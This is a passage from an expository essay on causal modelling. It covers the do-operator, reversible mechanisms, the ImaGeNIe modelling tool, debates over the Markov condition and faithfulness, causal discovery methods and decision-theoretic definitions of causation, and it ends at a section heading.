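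Dash's bicycle example shows that the do-operator can give physically wrong predictions. Suppose the wheel turns three times for each turn of the pedals, so pedaling at 60 turns a minute turns the wheel at 180. Using the do-operator to set the wheel to 90 removes the equation for the chain and leaves the pedals at 60. This prediction is right if someone turns the wheel at 90 while the rider holds the pedals at 60, because that would break the chain. But if the rider lets go of the pedals, the chain stays intact and the pedals turn at 30. Dash explains the error by noting that the do-operator specifies how to set a variable but not how to release one.

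A defender of the do-operator could reply that the model is too coarse. A more detailed model would include the forces on the pedals and on the wheel, each of which affects the speed of both parts. Letting go of the pedals and turning the wheel by hand would then be two ordinary interventions on forces, and no arrow would need to change direction. This works if every action on the bicycle passes through one of those forces, but it requires a larger model, and the modeller has to foresee which actions people might take.

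Simon's approach also has a weakness, because it treats two different situations alike. When someone turns the wheel of a bicycle, the wheel moves the chain, which moves the pedals. When the police reduce drunk driving to meet an accident target, drunk driving still affects accidents, not the other way round. Yet causal ordering draws an arrow from accidents to drunk driving, just as it draws one from wheel to pedals. The arrow from accidents to drunk driving is correct only as long as somebody keeps adjusting drunk driving to meet the target.

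Lu and colleagues explain that deleting arrows assumes that an imposed value makes a variable independent of its direct causes, which they consider reasonable when the relationship is strongly asymmetric. For instance, sunglasses protect our eyes from the sun, but putting them on doesn't make the sun go away. The do-operator is a good default for the many mechanisms of this kind because the user has to specify only a variable and a value.

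### Mechanisms that can work in either direction

A *reversible mechanism* can carry influence in either direction, depending on which of its variables someone controls from outside. For example, a car's engine usually turns its wheels, but on a descent in low gear the wheels turn the engine. Dash notes that the same is true of any system in which rigid gears connect two or more parts.

Whether a mechanism is reversible doesn't depend on whether its effect can be undone later. Turning off a switch undoes the effect of turning it on, but the mechanism runs only from switch to lamp, since unscrewing the bulb doesn't move the switch. Measles can pass from either of two sisters to the other, so that mechanism is reversible, but curing the first sister doesn't cure the second. A reversible mechanism also doesn't require anything to run backwards in time, since the cause still doesn't come after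 its effect when the wheels drive the engine.

Dash also describes a case where reversibility is only apparent, because a population mixes two kinds of system. Suppose pairs of friends always go to the gym together or not at all. In half the pairs Anna decides, in the other half Beth decides, and whoever decides goes on 40 percent of days. If we make every Anna go, every Beth in the first half goes too. Those in the second half still go 40 percent of the time, so 70 percent of the Beths go overall. Making every Beth go has the same effect on the Annas. Each woman's attendance therefore seems to cause the other's, although within any one pair only the decider's attendance affects her friend's.

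An arrow in a Bayesian network has only one direction, so a single arrow between engine and wheels can't represent both ways of driving. The modeller needs a second network with the arrow reversed, and its new table is hard to find. Druzdzel and van Leijen (2001) studied this problem in *Causal reversibility in Bayesian networks*. Lu and colleagues credit them with finding special conditions under which a network's tables can be reversed after a manipulation.

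When a mechanism is reversed, the probability table that Bayes' rule gives for it is usually wrong. Suppose that a telegraph line between an eastern and a western station garbles one signal in ten, turning a dot into a dash or a dash into a dot, whichever station is sending. If 20 percent of the signals the eastern station sends are dots, then 26 percent of the signals the western station receives are dots, made up of 18 percent that were sent as dots and 8 percent that were sent as dashes. By Bayes' rule, a dot received in the west was sent as a dot with probability 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. But if the western station sends a dot, the eastern station receives a dot with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule gives 0.69 because it uses how often the eastern station sends dots, which doesn't matter when the western station is sending.

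### What the table has to satisfy

To find when a reversal is correct, we write the table as an equation with an error variable, y = f(x, ε), as in Theorem 1. When X drives Y, we choose x and the equation gives y. When Y drives X, we choose y and solve the same equation for x. For one equation to describe both directions, it must have exactly one solution x for every y and every value of ε. The error must also have the same distribution in both directions and be independent of whichever variable drives the other.

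For two-valued variables, there are only two one-to-one matchings. Either Y copies X or Y is the opposite of X. If Y copies X with probability p, the table must be

$$\Pr(Y \mid X) = p, \qquad \Pr(Y \mid \text{not } X) = 1 - p$$

so the two numbers must add up to 1. The telegraph line meets this condition with 0.9 and 0.1. The two-node network with 0.7 and 0.2 doesn't, so no equation that reproduces its table can work in both directions.

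To reverse a mechanism from X to Y, the two variables must have the same number of values. If the table of Pr(y | do(x)) has a row for each value of X and a column for each value of Y, the probabilities in each column must add up to 1, as those in each row always do. Every such table is a mixture of one-to-one matchings between the values of X and Y (Birkhoff's theorem). We reverse the mechanism by reading the table the other way, so that Pr(x | do(y)) in the new network equals Pr(y | do(x)) in the old one. Bayes' rule gives the same table only if every value of X was equally likely initially. If Y has other parents, the columns must add up to 1 for each combination of their values.

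Even a table that meets the condition may describe a mechanism that can't be reversed. For the telegraph line, Theorem 1's recipe uses a shared error with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1. If the error is below 0.1, the western station receives a dot whatever the eastern one sends, so the equation has no unique solution for the signal sent. The mechanism can be reversed if the ranges are taken from opposite ends of the interval, so that the line copies the signal when the error is at most 0.9 and swaps it otherwise. Both versions have the same table, so it's impossible to tell which is right from signals sent from east to west, but an engineer who knows how the line garbles signals might be able to tell.

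The condition excludes some mechanisms that are reversible in practice. Suppose a clutch slips 5 percent of the time. If the engine is turning, the wheels turn with probability 0.95, and if the engine is still, so are the wheels. These probabilities, 0.95 and 0, don't add up to 1. When the clutch slips, the equation makes the wheels still whatever the engine does, so it has no solution if the wheels are turning. On a downhill stretch, however, a slipping clutch leaves the engine still while the wheels turn. If it slips equally often in both directions, turning wheels turn the engine with probability 0.95. Bayes' rule would give a probability of 1, and nobody could derive 0.95 from the uphill table alone, so the modeller has to supply a separate table for driving downhill.

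Mechanisms with continuous variables are often easier to reverse. The equation y = x + ε, for example, has exactly one solution for x, namely x = y − ε. Suppose x and ε are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the mechanism is reversible and someone sets y to 2, x will be 2 on average. If we only observe that y is 2, our best estimate of x is 1, because we expect half of the deviation to come from the error.

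### Building networks from stored mechanisms

If mechanisms have no fixed direction until they are part of a system, a library can store them without arrows, and modellers can reuse them in systems where they run in different directions. Lu and colleagues used this idea to build ImaGeNIe, a module of the network-modelling software GeNIe. They built it because earlier research had given modellers much more help with estimating probabilities than with choosing a network's structure. They cite evidence that the quality of a model's advice depends more on its structure than on the precision of its numbers.

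ImaGeNIe's library stores each mechanism as a list of its variables, with an equation or a probability table if one is available. It also records whether people can manipulate or observe each variable. The user typically starts with a variable of interest, adds one related mechanism at a time, and decides which variables to treat as exogenous. The program works out the arrows after each step.

Simon's procedure needs a self-contained set of equations, but an unfinished model usually has too few. Lu and colleagues therefore extended the procedure. The extended version solves equations in rounds, as before, until no self-contained subset is left. For each remaining equation, it then draws arrows from the solved variables to the unsolved ones and joins the unsolved ones with undirected lines. These lines show the user where the model still needs another mechanism or exogenous variable.

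They demonstrate the program with a university budget officer who wants to plan class sizes. The officer has already entered the number of students and the number of faculty and now adds

$$\text{class size} = \frac{\text{students} \times \text{class load}}{\text{faculty} \times \text{teaching load}}$$

where the class load is 15 for each student. The teaching load has no value yet, so the program joins class size and teaching load with an undirected line. When the officer sets the teaching load to 6, the line becomes an arrow from teaching load to class size.

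The officer then brings in a mechanism for faculty salaries. ImaGeNIe gives its variables for students and faculty new names, because it doesn't assume that they are the same quantities as those already in the model. The officer has to merge them. With tuition at 1,200, other income at 30 million and overhead at 48 percent, the equation is

$$\text{salary} = \frac{30{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}200 \times \text{students}}{1.48 \times \text{faculty}}$$

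Finally, the officer wants to fix the class size at 15. This gives the model one equation too many, so the program lists the model's mechanisms and prompts the officer to release one. In the demonstration, the officer releases the teaching load, and the arrow between teaching load and class size reverses. The table compares this choice with two others for an imaginary university with 12,000 students and 1,200 faculty.

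| Equation released | Class size | Teaching load | Faculty | Students | Average salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 25 | 6 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 25,000 |
| teaching load | 15 | 10 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 25,000 |
| number of faculty | 15 | 6 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| number of students | 15 | 6 | 1,200 | 7,200 | 21,757 |

Setting class size to 15 with the do-operator would remove the equation for class size and leave the other values unchanged. But 12,000 students who take 15 classes each need 180,000 places, while 1,200 faculty who each teach 6 classes of 15 provide only 108,000. The equation is arithmetic, so no policy can suspend it. Simon's approach is better here because the officer must decide whether to have faculty teach more, hire more staff, or admit fewer students.

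ImaGeNIe can update a model's numerical part after such a change when the mechanisms have explicit equations, which it tries to solve algebraically for the new unknowns. Probability tables are harder to update because a manipulation that reverses an arrow may make the old table invalid. Lu and colleagues refer to Druzdzel and van Leijen's conditions for reversing tables and leave models that mix equations and tables for future work. A user can therefore have the right graph after a manipulation but still need new probabilities for it.

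Lu and colleagues guarantee that the graph is causal if the equations stored in the library reflect the real mechanisms, which is the same condition that Theorem 3 imposes. The program can't check whether the equations meet this condition.

Their original paper illustrates the program with the budget session but doesn't test it on users. Lu and Druzdzel (2009), in *Interactive construction of graphical decision models based on causal mechanisms*, later reported empirical evidence that ImaGeNIe can effectively help people construct decision models. Determining whether a model built with the program correctly predicts a policy's effects would require comparing its predictions with the policy's actual results.

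## Whether mechanisms guarantee the independences a network asserts

A Bayesian network must satisfy the Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known. Druzdzel and Simon state Theorem 3 only in terms of mechanisms and exogenous variables, and they warn that "a causal structure does not necessarily imply independences". Deriving the independences from the mechanisms requires a further argument, which depends on the error variables.

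### Deriving the Markov condition from equations

Suppose that each variable X has an equation X = f(parents, ε), that the graph of these equations has no cycles, and that the errors are all independent. The Markov condition then follows in four steps:

1. Since there are no cycles, we can solve the equations for all of X's non-descendants before we reach X.
2. The values of the non-descendants therefore depend only on errors other than X's own error, ε.
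3. Since the errors are independent, ε is independent of all the non-descendants taken together, including X's parents.
4. Once the parents have the values p, X equals f(p, ε). The other non-descendants tell us nothing about ε, so they tell us nothing more about X.

If n stands for the values of all the non-descendants, the last two steps are

$$\Pr(X = x \mid n) = \Pr(f(p, \varepsilon) = x \mid n) = \Pr(f(p, \varepsilon) = x)$$

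and the last expression depends only on p.

The product of tables that defines a network follows from the Markov condition. We list parents before children and write the joint distribution as Pr(x₁) Pr(x₂ | x₁) Pr(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition*, the variables listed before xᵢ include all its parents and none of its descendants, so the Markov condition lets us drop all but the parents from each factor.

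The proof works for any functions, linear or not, but it needs both of the other assumptions. If slippery grass led someone to turn off the sprinkler, the sprinkler would depend on the error in the equation for wet grass, and step 2 would fail. Step 3 needs the errors to be jointly independent, not just independent in pairs. For example, if a lamp lights when two fair coins match, any two of the three are independent, but the two coins together determine the lamp. If the errors of three unconnected variables followed this pattern, the Markov condition would fail even though every pair of variables was independent.

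Glymour (2009), in *Causation and Statistical Inference*, similarly states that the product formula holds whenever parents determine each variable and the roots, which here include the errors, are jointly independent. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, builds a theory of causation on these two ingredients, recursively structured laws and independent exogenous quantities.

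Mechanisms supply the equations, but they don't make the errors independent. Heckerman (2013) uses a car to show this in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, which first appeared in 1995. The battery and the fuel supply affect whether the car starts, and starting affects whether it moves. Heckerman treats each mechanism as a variable that records how an effect would respond to every setting of its causes. Normally the car moves if and only if it starts, but if a parking attendant has clamped a tyre, it doesn't move whether or not it starts.

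Pearl requires such mechanism variables to be independent. Heckerman doesn't, because "dependent mechanisms cannot be excluded in general". Suppose frost can both keep an engine from starting and freeze the brakes. Among cars that have started, a weak battery then suggests that the morning was mild, and so that the brakes aren't frozen and the car will move. The battery is therefore informative about movement even when we know the car has started, which the graph rules out. Adding temperature to the model solves the problem, just as recording family wealth would in the tutoring example.

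### Cartwright's chemical factory

*Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition* (Cartwright, 1999) describes a case in which there may be no variable to add. A factory runs a process that yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8, and it yields a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. The process causes both substances, and neither causes the other, so the graph is chemical ← process → pollutant. By the Markov condition, the two substances should be independent given that the process is running.

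| Outcome of 100 runs | Expected under the Markov condition | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and pollutant | 64 | 80 |
| Chemical only | 16 | 0 |
| Pollutant only | 16 | 0 |
| Neither | 4 | 20 |

A regulator who relied on this network would expect 16 clean batches in every 100 runs but would find none. Adding an arrow from chemical to pollutant would correct the probabilities, but it would also imply that pouring the chemical into its tank from a lorry raises the chance of pollution from 0.8 to 1. No Bayesian network with only these three variables gets both the probabilities and the effects of interventions right.

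In the equations, each substance appears if the process is running and ε ≤ 0.8. Step 3 of the proof fails because both equations contain the same error term ε.

The obvious reply is that the model omits a step. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) defend the Markov condition against many such criticisms and suggest that the missing variable is whether the reaction fires. On their account, the reaction fires in 80 percent of runs and always yields both substances when it does. The two substances are then independent given the reaction, just as the lift and the lights are independent given the power cut. Cartwright replied, in an answer reprinted in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (Cartwright, 2009), that the example never included such a step.

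Hausman and Woodward are probably right about a real chemical plant, since chemists could look for the intermediate event and would expect to find it. But a single process that produces two effects jointly by chance, with no intermediate event, would be enough to sustain the objection, and physics offers better candidates than chemistry. A particle at rest can decay into two fragments that move in opposite directions. If we find one on the left, we know the other is on the right, yet on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing about the particle before it decayed determined the direction.

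Papineau lists several apparent exceptions to the principle that correlated quantities must be causally linked. One is the correlation between entangled particles. Another is the correlation between sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen since 1800. The Venice case is less troubling for the Markov condition because successive years, unlike repeated measurements of entangled particles, are not independent samples from one distribution.

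The fragments are correlated because momentum is conserved, which is a constraint on the outcome and not a further cause. Forré and Mooij allow for such constraints when they list possible explanations for the correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes. Their list includes causation in either direction, feedback, selection, a common cause and "functional constraints", such as imaginary regulations that keep prizes and chocolate imports in proportion.

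A modeller can represent such a constraint with a two-headed arrow, the usual symbol for a hidden common cause, because the two effects likewise stay dependent given their known causes, but interfering with one doesn't change the other. The resulting model describes the factory correctly, but it is no longer the kind of Bayesian network that Theorem 3 covers.

### Does the factory have separate mechanisms?

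The factory's graph has two families that would each need a separate mechanism under Theorem 3, process with chemical and process with pollutant.

If a single reaction makes both substances, nobody can stop it from making the pollutant while it makes the chemical, so there is only one mechanism. Condition 1 then fails, and the factory is not a counterexample to the theorem. But Simon's method can't handle the factory, because three variables need three equations and the system has only two, one that sets the process from outside and one for the reaction. Adding the equation "chemical = pollutant", which is true of every run, would give the causal ordering process → chemical → pollutant, with the right probabilities. But this equation stops being true once the lorry arrives, so it isn't structural.

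Suppose that, after the reaction, separate pipes carry the chemical and the pollutant to separate tanks. An engineer can put a filter in either pipe without affecting the other. This suggests that there are two mechanisms after all, each changeable on its own, and that both conditions of Theorem 3 hold. The graph also correctly shows which interventions affect which variables. Yet no probability tables on that graph can reproduce the 80 and the 20.

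So mechanisms count as "separate" only if they can be changed separately and chance in each is independent of chance in the others, as the stronger reading of Theorem 3 requires. On this reading the factory fails condition 1 and the theorem still holds, but the condition becomes much harder to check. The clutch test shows that a mechanism is present and that someone can disengage it, but not that the clutch's failures are independent of failures elsewhere in the car.

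### Modularity and the Markov condition

Hausman and Woodward argue that the Markov condition is implicit in the more basic view that people can use causes to manipulate effects, so anyone who rejects the condition must also reject that view.

Their argument relies on modularity and goes roughly as follows. Suppose that X doesn't cause Y, but the two remain dependent when we hold X's parents fixed. The remaining variation in X must come from influences specific to X, which act on it much as an intervention would. If Y varies with these influences, it would also respond to interventions on X, so X causes Y after all.

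The factory shows which step is doubtful. While the process is running, the probability of pollution is:

| What happens to the chemical | Probability of pollution |
|---|---|
| We observe that it is present | 1 |
| We observe that it is absent | 0 |
| Someone pours it into its tank | 0.8 |
| Someone drains its tank | 0.8 |

Intervening on the chemical never affects the pollutant, so the factory is modular in the relevant sense. The Markov condition still fails because the same chance event produces both the chemical and the pollutant, so the chemical's natural variation doesn't act like an intervention.

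Hausman and Woodward (2004) argue in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* that violations of the Markov condition also violate widely shared expectations that there are no "spontaneous correlations" and that dependence under interventions is related to dependence without them. The factory violates these expectations, but it remains open whether that makes such a factory impossible or merely surprising.

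Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, accepted that Cartwright had exposed "some gaps and difficulties" and rebuilt their argument. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that the new proof was invalid too. On Cartwright's reading, its premise is that any relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

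*Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) also finds the argument invalid and its conclusion substantially weaker than the Markov condition. It traces the invalidity to two features of modularity. First, modularity concerns independence between pairs of variables, which isn't enough, as the two coins and the lamp show. Second, the interventions break arrows. Someone who fills the chemical tank from a lorry overrides the reaction's effect on that tank, and so learns nothing about how the reaction's two products are normally related. A stronger version of modularity would make the argument valid, but the comment expresses doubt that this would give much new insight into why the Markov condition holds.

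Cartwright also denies that all causal systems are modular. *Modularity* (Cartwright 2001) distinguishes two versions of modularity. The first is the familiar assumption that the laws for one variable can change while the rest stay the same. The second requires each effect to have a cause of its own that can set it to any value and affects nothing else in the system except through that effect. An independent error variable with enough range would be such a cause. Most of the argument concerns this second version.

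The main example is a toaster in which a lever moves the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. Bolts hold the rack to the lever, so the rack moves exactly as the lever does, and no cause can move only the rack. Cartwright objects to counting the bolting as such a cause, because this confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the facts that make it work as it does.

This example does little to weaken the mechanism-based account. A bolted joint is the kind of mechanism a structural equation describes, and someone can remove it with a spanner. The Markov condition also holds, because the equation for the rack has no error term that could depend on anything.

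Cartwright's sealed device is a harder case. It works only in a vacuum, and its builders have sealed it so that nobody can affect one part without affecting all the others. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build such a device or nothing inside it would cause anything, and both conclusions seem wrong. Druzdzel and Simon's account can accommodate the device only if "could change" includes changes that an engineer could have made before sealing it.

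People may want modularity to be universal because they confuse what makes a causal claim true with what makes it easy to test, a suggestion Cartwright credits to the philosopher Arthur Fine. Suppose a dial raises x by 2 units, and each unit of x raises an outcome by 3. The dial also raises another variable by 1 unit, and each unit of that variable raises the outcome by 4. Turning the dial then raises the outcome by 10, or 5 for each unit of x. An experimenter who knows about the route through the other variable can subtract its share, 4/2 = 2, and get the correct answer of 3. In a modular system the experimenter could choose a dial that affects the outcome only through x, but would still have to know that there was no other route.

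### Faithfulness and influences that cancel

Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition: every independence in the distribution follows from the graph.

The toaster isn't faithful, because it has an independence that its graph doesn't imply. We can infer the lever's position exactly from the rack's, so once we know the rack's position, learning the lever's gives no more information about the circuit. But the graph has an arrow from the lever to the circuit, so it doesn't imply that the two are independent given the rack. *Factored space models* (2024) treats d-separation as undefined for variables that are deterministic functions of others, such as A = X + Y + Z. It proposes a different criterion, structural independence, that covers them.

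Faithfulness can also fail when two influences cancel. Let X be hours of exercise, Z the number of snacks a person eats and Y their change in weight, all measured from their averages:

$$Z = 2X + \varepsilon_Z, \qquad Y = 3Z - 6X + \varepsilon_Y$$

Each hour of exercise leads to two more snacks, which add 6 units of weight, and it also burns off 6 units. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

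$$Y = 6X + 3\varepsilon_Z - 6X + \varepsilon_Y = 3\varepsilon_Z + \varepsilon_Y$$

Exercise has disappeared from the equation for weight, so it is independent of weight. But if someone fixes the number of snacks, each hour of exercise still lowers weight by 6 units.

A method that assumes faithfulness would infer the wrong structure here. Exercise and weight are independent but become dependent among people who eat the same number of snacks, which is the pattern of a collider, exercise → snacks ← weight. If X and both errors are normally distributed with variance 1, a collider model with the equation Z = 2X + 0.3Y + e, where e has variance 0.1 and is independent of X and Y, gives the same joint distribution. In this wrong model, exercise would not affect the weight of a person whose diet was fixed.

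This is why Druzdzel and Simon refused to build faithfulness into the definition of cause. On their account, exercise is a cause of weight because it takes part in the mechanism that determines weight, whatever the coefficients are. Papineau concludes more broadly that theories identifying causal structure with patterns of correlation can't be right, because faithfulness has exceptions and some correlations occur without causal links.

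Faithfulness may still be a reasonable assumption for causal discovery. Glymour reports that it holds with probability 1 if the coefficients of a linear model, or the probabilities in a discrete one, come from a smooth distribution. In the exercise example, faithfulness fails only if the direct effect is exactly −6, and a coefficient drawn at random would almost never have that value.

One problem with this defence is that some systems cancel influences by design. A good thermostat makes the indoor temperature nearly independent of the weather because it turns up the heating when it is cold outside. Dash raises a related question about systems that have settled into equilibrium.

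The other problem is near-cancellation. If the direct effect is −5.9, the correlation between exercise and weight is about 0.03, and a researcher would need nearly 8,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the direct effect is −5.99, the researcher would need close to 800,000. Glymour describes the results that rely on faithfulness as *pointwise* consistent, meaning the method approaches the truth as the sample grows, but the sample size it needs depends on the truth. Only *uniform* consistency would guarantee confidence intervals that shrink to nothing as the sample grows.

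### What independences can and cannot orient

Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences. This happens exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents aren't joined to each other. Constraint-based discovery uses tests of independence to find the class of equivalent graphs that fits the data. A typical method starts by joining every pair of variables and then proceeds as follows:

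1. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent given some set of the others, and record that set.
2. Find every chain A – B – C in which A and C aren't joined. If B wasn't in the set that separated A from C, make B a collider, A → B ← C.
3. Orient any other line whose opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

For Pearl's lawn, step 1 leaves the five lines of the true graph. Step 2 gives rain → wet ← sprinkler, because the set that separates rain from the sprinkler contains only the season, not wet grass. Step 3 gives wet → slippery, because the reverse would make wet grass a collider between rain and slipperiness. The lines from the season to rain and to the sprinkler stay undirected, so this method can't rule out that rain determines the season, however many lawns we observe.

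A third variable can sometimes settle the direction of causation between two correlated variables, X and Y. Papineau notes that if it is correlated with Y but not with X, then X causes Y. But such a variable may not exist, and the inference also assumes *causal sufficiency*, meaning that the data include every common cause of the variables studied. In Papineau's example, anxiety and weight are uncorrelated with each other but both are correlated with high blood pressure, which suggests that each causes it. If social class affected both anxiety and blood pressure, the same correlations could appear even if anxiety had no effect on blood pressure.

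When every pair of variables is joined, independences orient nothing. Glymour discusses a puzzle of this kind that the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick posed in 1981. They asked what to do with the same data in two different settings. In one, the variables are medical treatment, recovery and sex. In the other, they are the variety of a plant, its yield and its height. The following numbers have the right pattern:

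| | Treated patients, or white plants | Untreated patients, or black plants |
|---|---|---|
| Men, or tall plants | 18 of 30 do well (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women, or short plants | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Doctors should withhold the treatment. Sex affects recovery, and more men than women received the treatment, so we have to compare patients of the same sex. Averaged over equal numbers of men and women, 40 percent recover with treatment and 50 percent without. The farmer, however, should plant the white variety. Variety affects yield partly by affecting height, so comparing only plants of the same height would leave out part of the effect.

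No amount of such data could distinguish the doctor's graph from the farmer's, because all six ways of orienting three variables, each joined to the other two, without a cycle are Markov equivalent. Knowledge about what comes from outside, which is condition 2 of Theorem 3, separates the two cases. Where that knowledge is missing, experiments can replace it. Glymour reports that independently randomising several variables at once exponentially reduces the number of experiments needed to find all the causal relations among a set of variables.

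### Direction from the mechanisms themselves

If independences don't determine the causal direction, assumptions about the mechanisms might. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (Dhir, Power and van der Wilk, 2024) starts from the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, which implies that intervening on a cause changes the distribution of the cause but not the distribution of the effect given the cause.

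The two-node network shows how this can reveal a direction. Suppose X really causes Y, and something raises the probability of X from 0.4 to 0.8:

| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Y when X is true | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Y when X is false | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| X when Y is true | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| X when Y is false | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Only one number changes in the causal network's tables (the first three rows), while every number changes in the reversed network's tables (the last three). Data from two periods can therefore favour X → Y if we have reason to think that only one mechanism changed between them. The same test distinguishes a structural equation from a rewritten one.

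With data from a single setting, we need a stronger version of the principle, under which we can learn nothing about how the cause works from how common it is. That can fail when people choose the cause because of its effects. If doctors prescribe a drug more often in places where it works better, we can learn something about the drug's effect from how often it is prescribed.

Restricting the form of the mechanism can also reveal a direction, as in the models with added errors described earlier. In the exercise example, the misleading collider fits perfectly only because the errors are normal. Suppose instead that each of the two errors is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The error in the wrong equation, Z = 2X + 0.3Y + e, is then e = 0.1ε_Z − 0.3ε_Y.

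| ε_Z | ε_Y | Weight (Y) | Error in the wrong equation (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | −0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −0.4 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | 0.2 |

The error is still uncorrelated with weight, but weight now determines it completely, so it can't be an independent influence on snacking. Glymour describes a general result of this kind, which Shimizu and colleagues published in 2006. Data can identify the whole graph if the system is linear, its variables aren't normally distributed, none is a deterministic function of the others, and nothing relevant is hidden. The method doesn't require faithfulness, so it works even when influences cancel exactly.

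To avoid such strict assumptions about form, Dhir and colleagues allow flexible models in each direction but put prior probabilities on the models' details. The prior for the cause is independent of the prior for the mechanism. Reversing the arrow usually makes the two priors dependent, so the two directions can assign different probabilities to the same data.

A small calculation shows both how this works and how it can mislead. Suppose 50 of a firm's 100 machines stand in a damp hall, and 10 of the 100 break down. We give each of the three probabilities in each network an independent prior, uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging over these priors, the evidence for damp → breakdown relative to breakdown → damp is

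$$\frac{(10 + 1)(90 + 1)}{(50 + 1)(50 + 1)} = \frac{1001}{2601} \approx 0.38$$

The data favour the wrong direction by 2.6 to 1, however many of the broken machines were in the damp hall. With a million machines in the same proportions, the ratio would be only 2.8 to 1. This preference comes entirely from the uniform priors, under which a variable with an even split looks more like an effect.

Heckerman requires *likelihood equivalence*, which means that data alone never favour one Markov equivalent network over another. Two such networks are still different causal hypotheses, so a modeller can give them different prior probabilities. Heckerman also introduces *mechanism independence*, the assumption that the mechanisms are independent of one another. Together with several other assumptions, it allows methods designed for purely probabilistic networks to learn causal ones. Mechanism independence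 does not determine the direction of the arrow in a network like X → Y.

Dhir and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes choose the wrong direction. They tested it with a very flexible model of continuous variables on benchmark datasets generated in many different ways, and it outperformed earlier methods on a wide range of them. Most earlier methods did well only where their own assumptions held. The results are encouraging for pairs of variables, but the method assumes no hidden common cause, and Dhir and colleagues note that it offers little benefit when the relationships are linear.

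## Causal readings that start from decisions

Druzdzel and Simon start from mechanisms and work out what an action would do. Some decision theorists instead start from the actions someone could take, and define a cause by what depends on the choice.

### What decision analysts leave to the decision maker

A decision analyst helps a particular person make a particular choice. The influence diagram for that choice has a square node for each decision, an oval for each uncertain quantity and usually a node for the person's preferences. An arrow into an oval marks a probabilistic dependence, and an arrow into a square marks something the person will know when choosing.

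Suppose a smoker is deciding whether to quit. The analyst asks the smoker for the probability of lung cancer under each option, and the smoker answers 15 percent for continuing and 1 percent for quitting. These numbers are already predictions about the effects of acting, so the analyst can compare the options without using the word "cause".

Druzdzel and Simon call this a "finesse". To give those two numbers, the smoker must already have a view on whether smoking damages the lungs or merely tends to occur in people who get cancer anyway, so the analyst has only passed the causal question to the smoker.

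A planning program that generates its own options might propose a cigarette tax when the diagram has no node for the tax and nobody has estimated any probabilities for it. The program then has to derive those probabilities from causal information in the model.

Druzdzel and Simon add that even in an influence diagram, the arrows around a decision node are causal. An arrow out of the node represents the manipulation of a variable or an effect on the decision maker's utility, and an arrow into it represents information that causes the decision maker to choose differently.

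In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, first presented in 1994, Heckerman and Shachter (2013) explain that decision analysts had avoided causality largely because nobody had defined it precisely. Shachter had been among those who objected to the term "causal networks" in 1988. Heckerman and Shachter propose a definition that uses only terms from decision theory.

### Responsive and unresponsive variables

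Heckerman and Shachter give the fullest version in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995). They take three notions from the statistician Leonard Savage: acts, possible states of the world, and consequences. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth still in its shell. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The state of the world is whether the sixth egg is good. The act and the state together determine the consequence, so all uncertainty about the consequence comes from uncertainty about the state.

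The smoker's decision has two acts and two consequences, which gives four possible states:

| State | Type of smoker | After continuing | After quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmed by smoking | gets cancer | stays healthy |
| 2 | safe either way | stays healthy | stays healthy |
| 3 | ill either way | gets cancer | gets cancer |
| 4 | protected by smoking | stays healthy | gets cancer |

These are the same response types as in the solvent example, and here too nobody can observe which type a person is.

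A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every state the decision maker thinks possible, it has the same value whatever the choice. Cancer is therefore responsive to the smoker's decision unless states 1 and 4 are both impossible.

An unresponsive variable is always probabilistically independent of the decision, but a variable can be independent of the decision and still respond to it. If states 1 and 4 each have probability 0.1 and state 3 has probability 0.05, the chance of cancer is 15 percent whether the smoker quits or not. Yet the decision determines the outcome in states 1 and 4, which together account for one smoker in five.

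To define causes that aren't decisions, Heckerman and Shachter need a second relation. X is *unresponsive to D in states limited by Y* if the choice can change X only by also changing Y. Let Yₛ(a) be the value Y takes when the state is s and the decision maker chooses act a. The condition is then that, in every possible state s, any two acts a and b with

$$Y_s(a) = Y_s(b) \quad \text{also have} \quad X_s(a) = X_s(b)$$

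Their main example is a doctor who recommends a treatment that the patient may or may not take. The same structure fits a doctor who decides whether to advise a smoker to quit. The variables are then whether the patient goes on smoking and whether the patient gets cancer. Two acts and four consequences give 16 states, including these:

| Patient | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| follows advice, harmed by smoking | quits, no cancer | smokes, cancer |
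| follows advice, gets cancer anyway | quits, cancer | smokes, cancer |
| ignores advice, gets cancer | smokes, cancer | smokes, cancer |
| (impossible) | smokes, no cancer | smokes, cancer |

In the last row, the advice changes whether the patient gets cancer without changing whether the patient smokes. If we rule out the four states of this kind, cancer is unresponsive to advice in states limited by smoking.

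### Causes with respect to a decision

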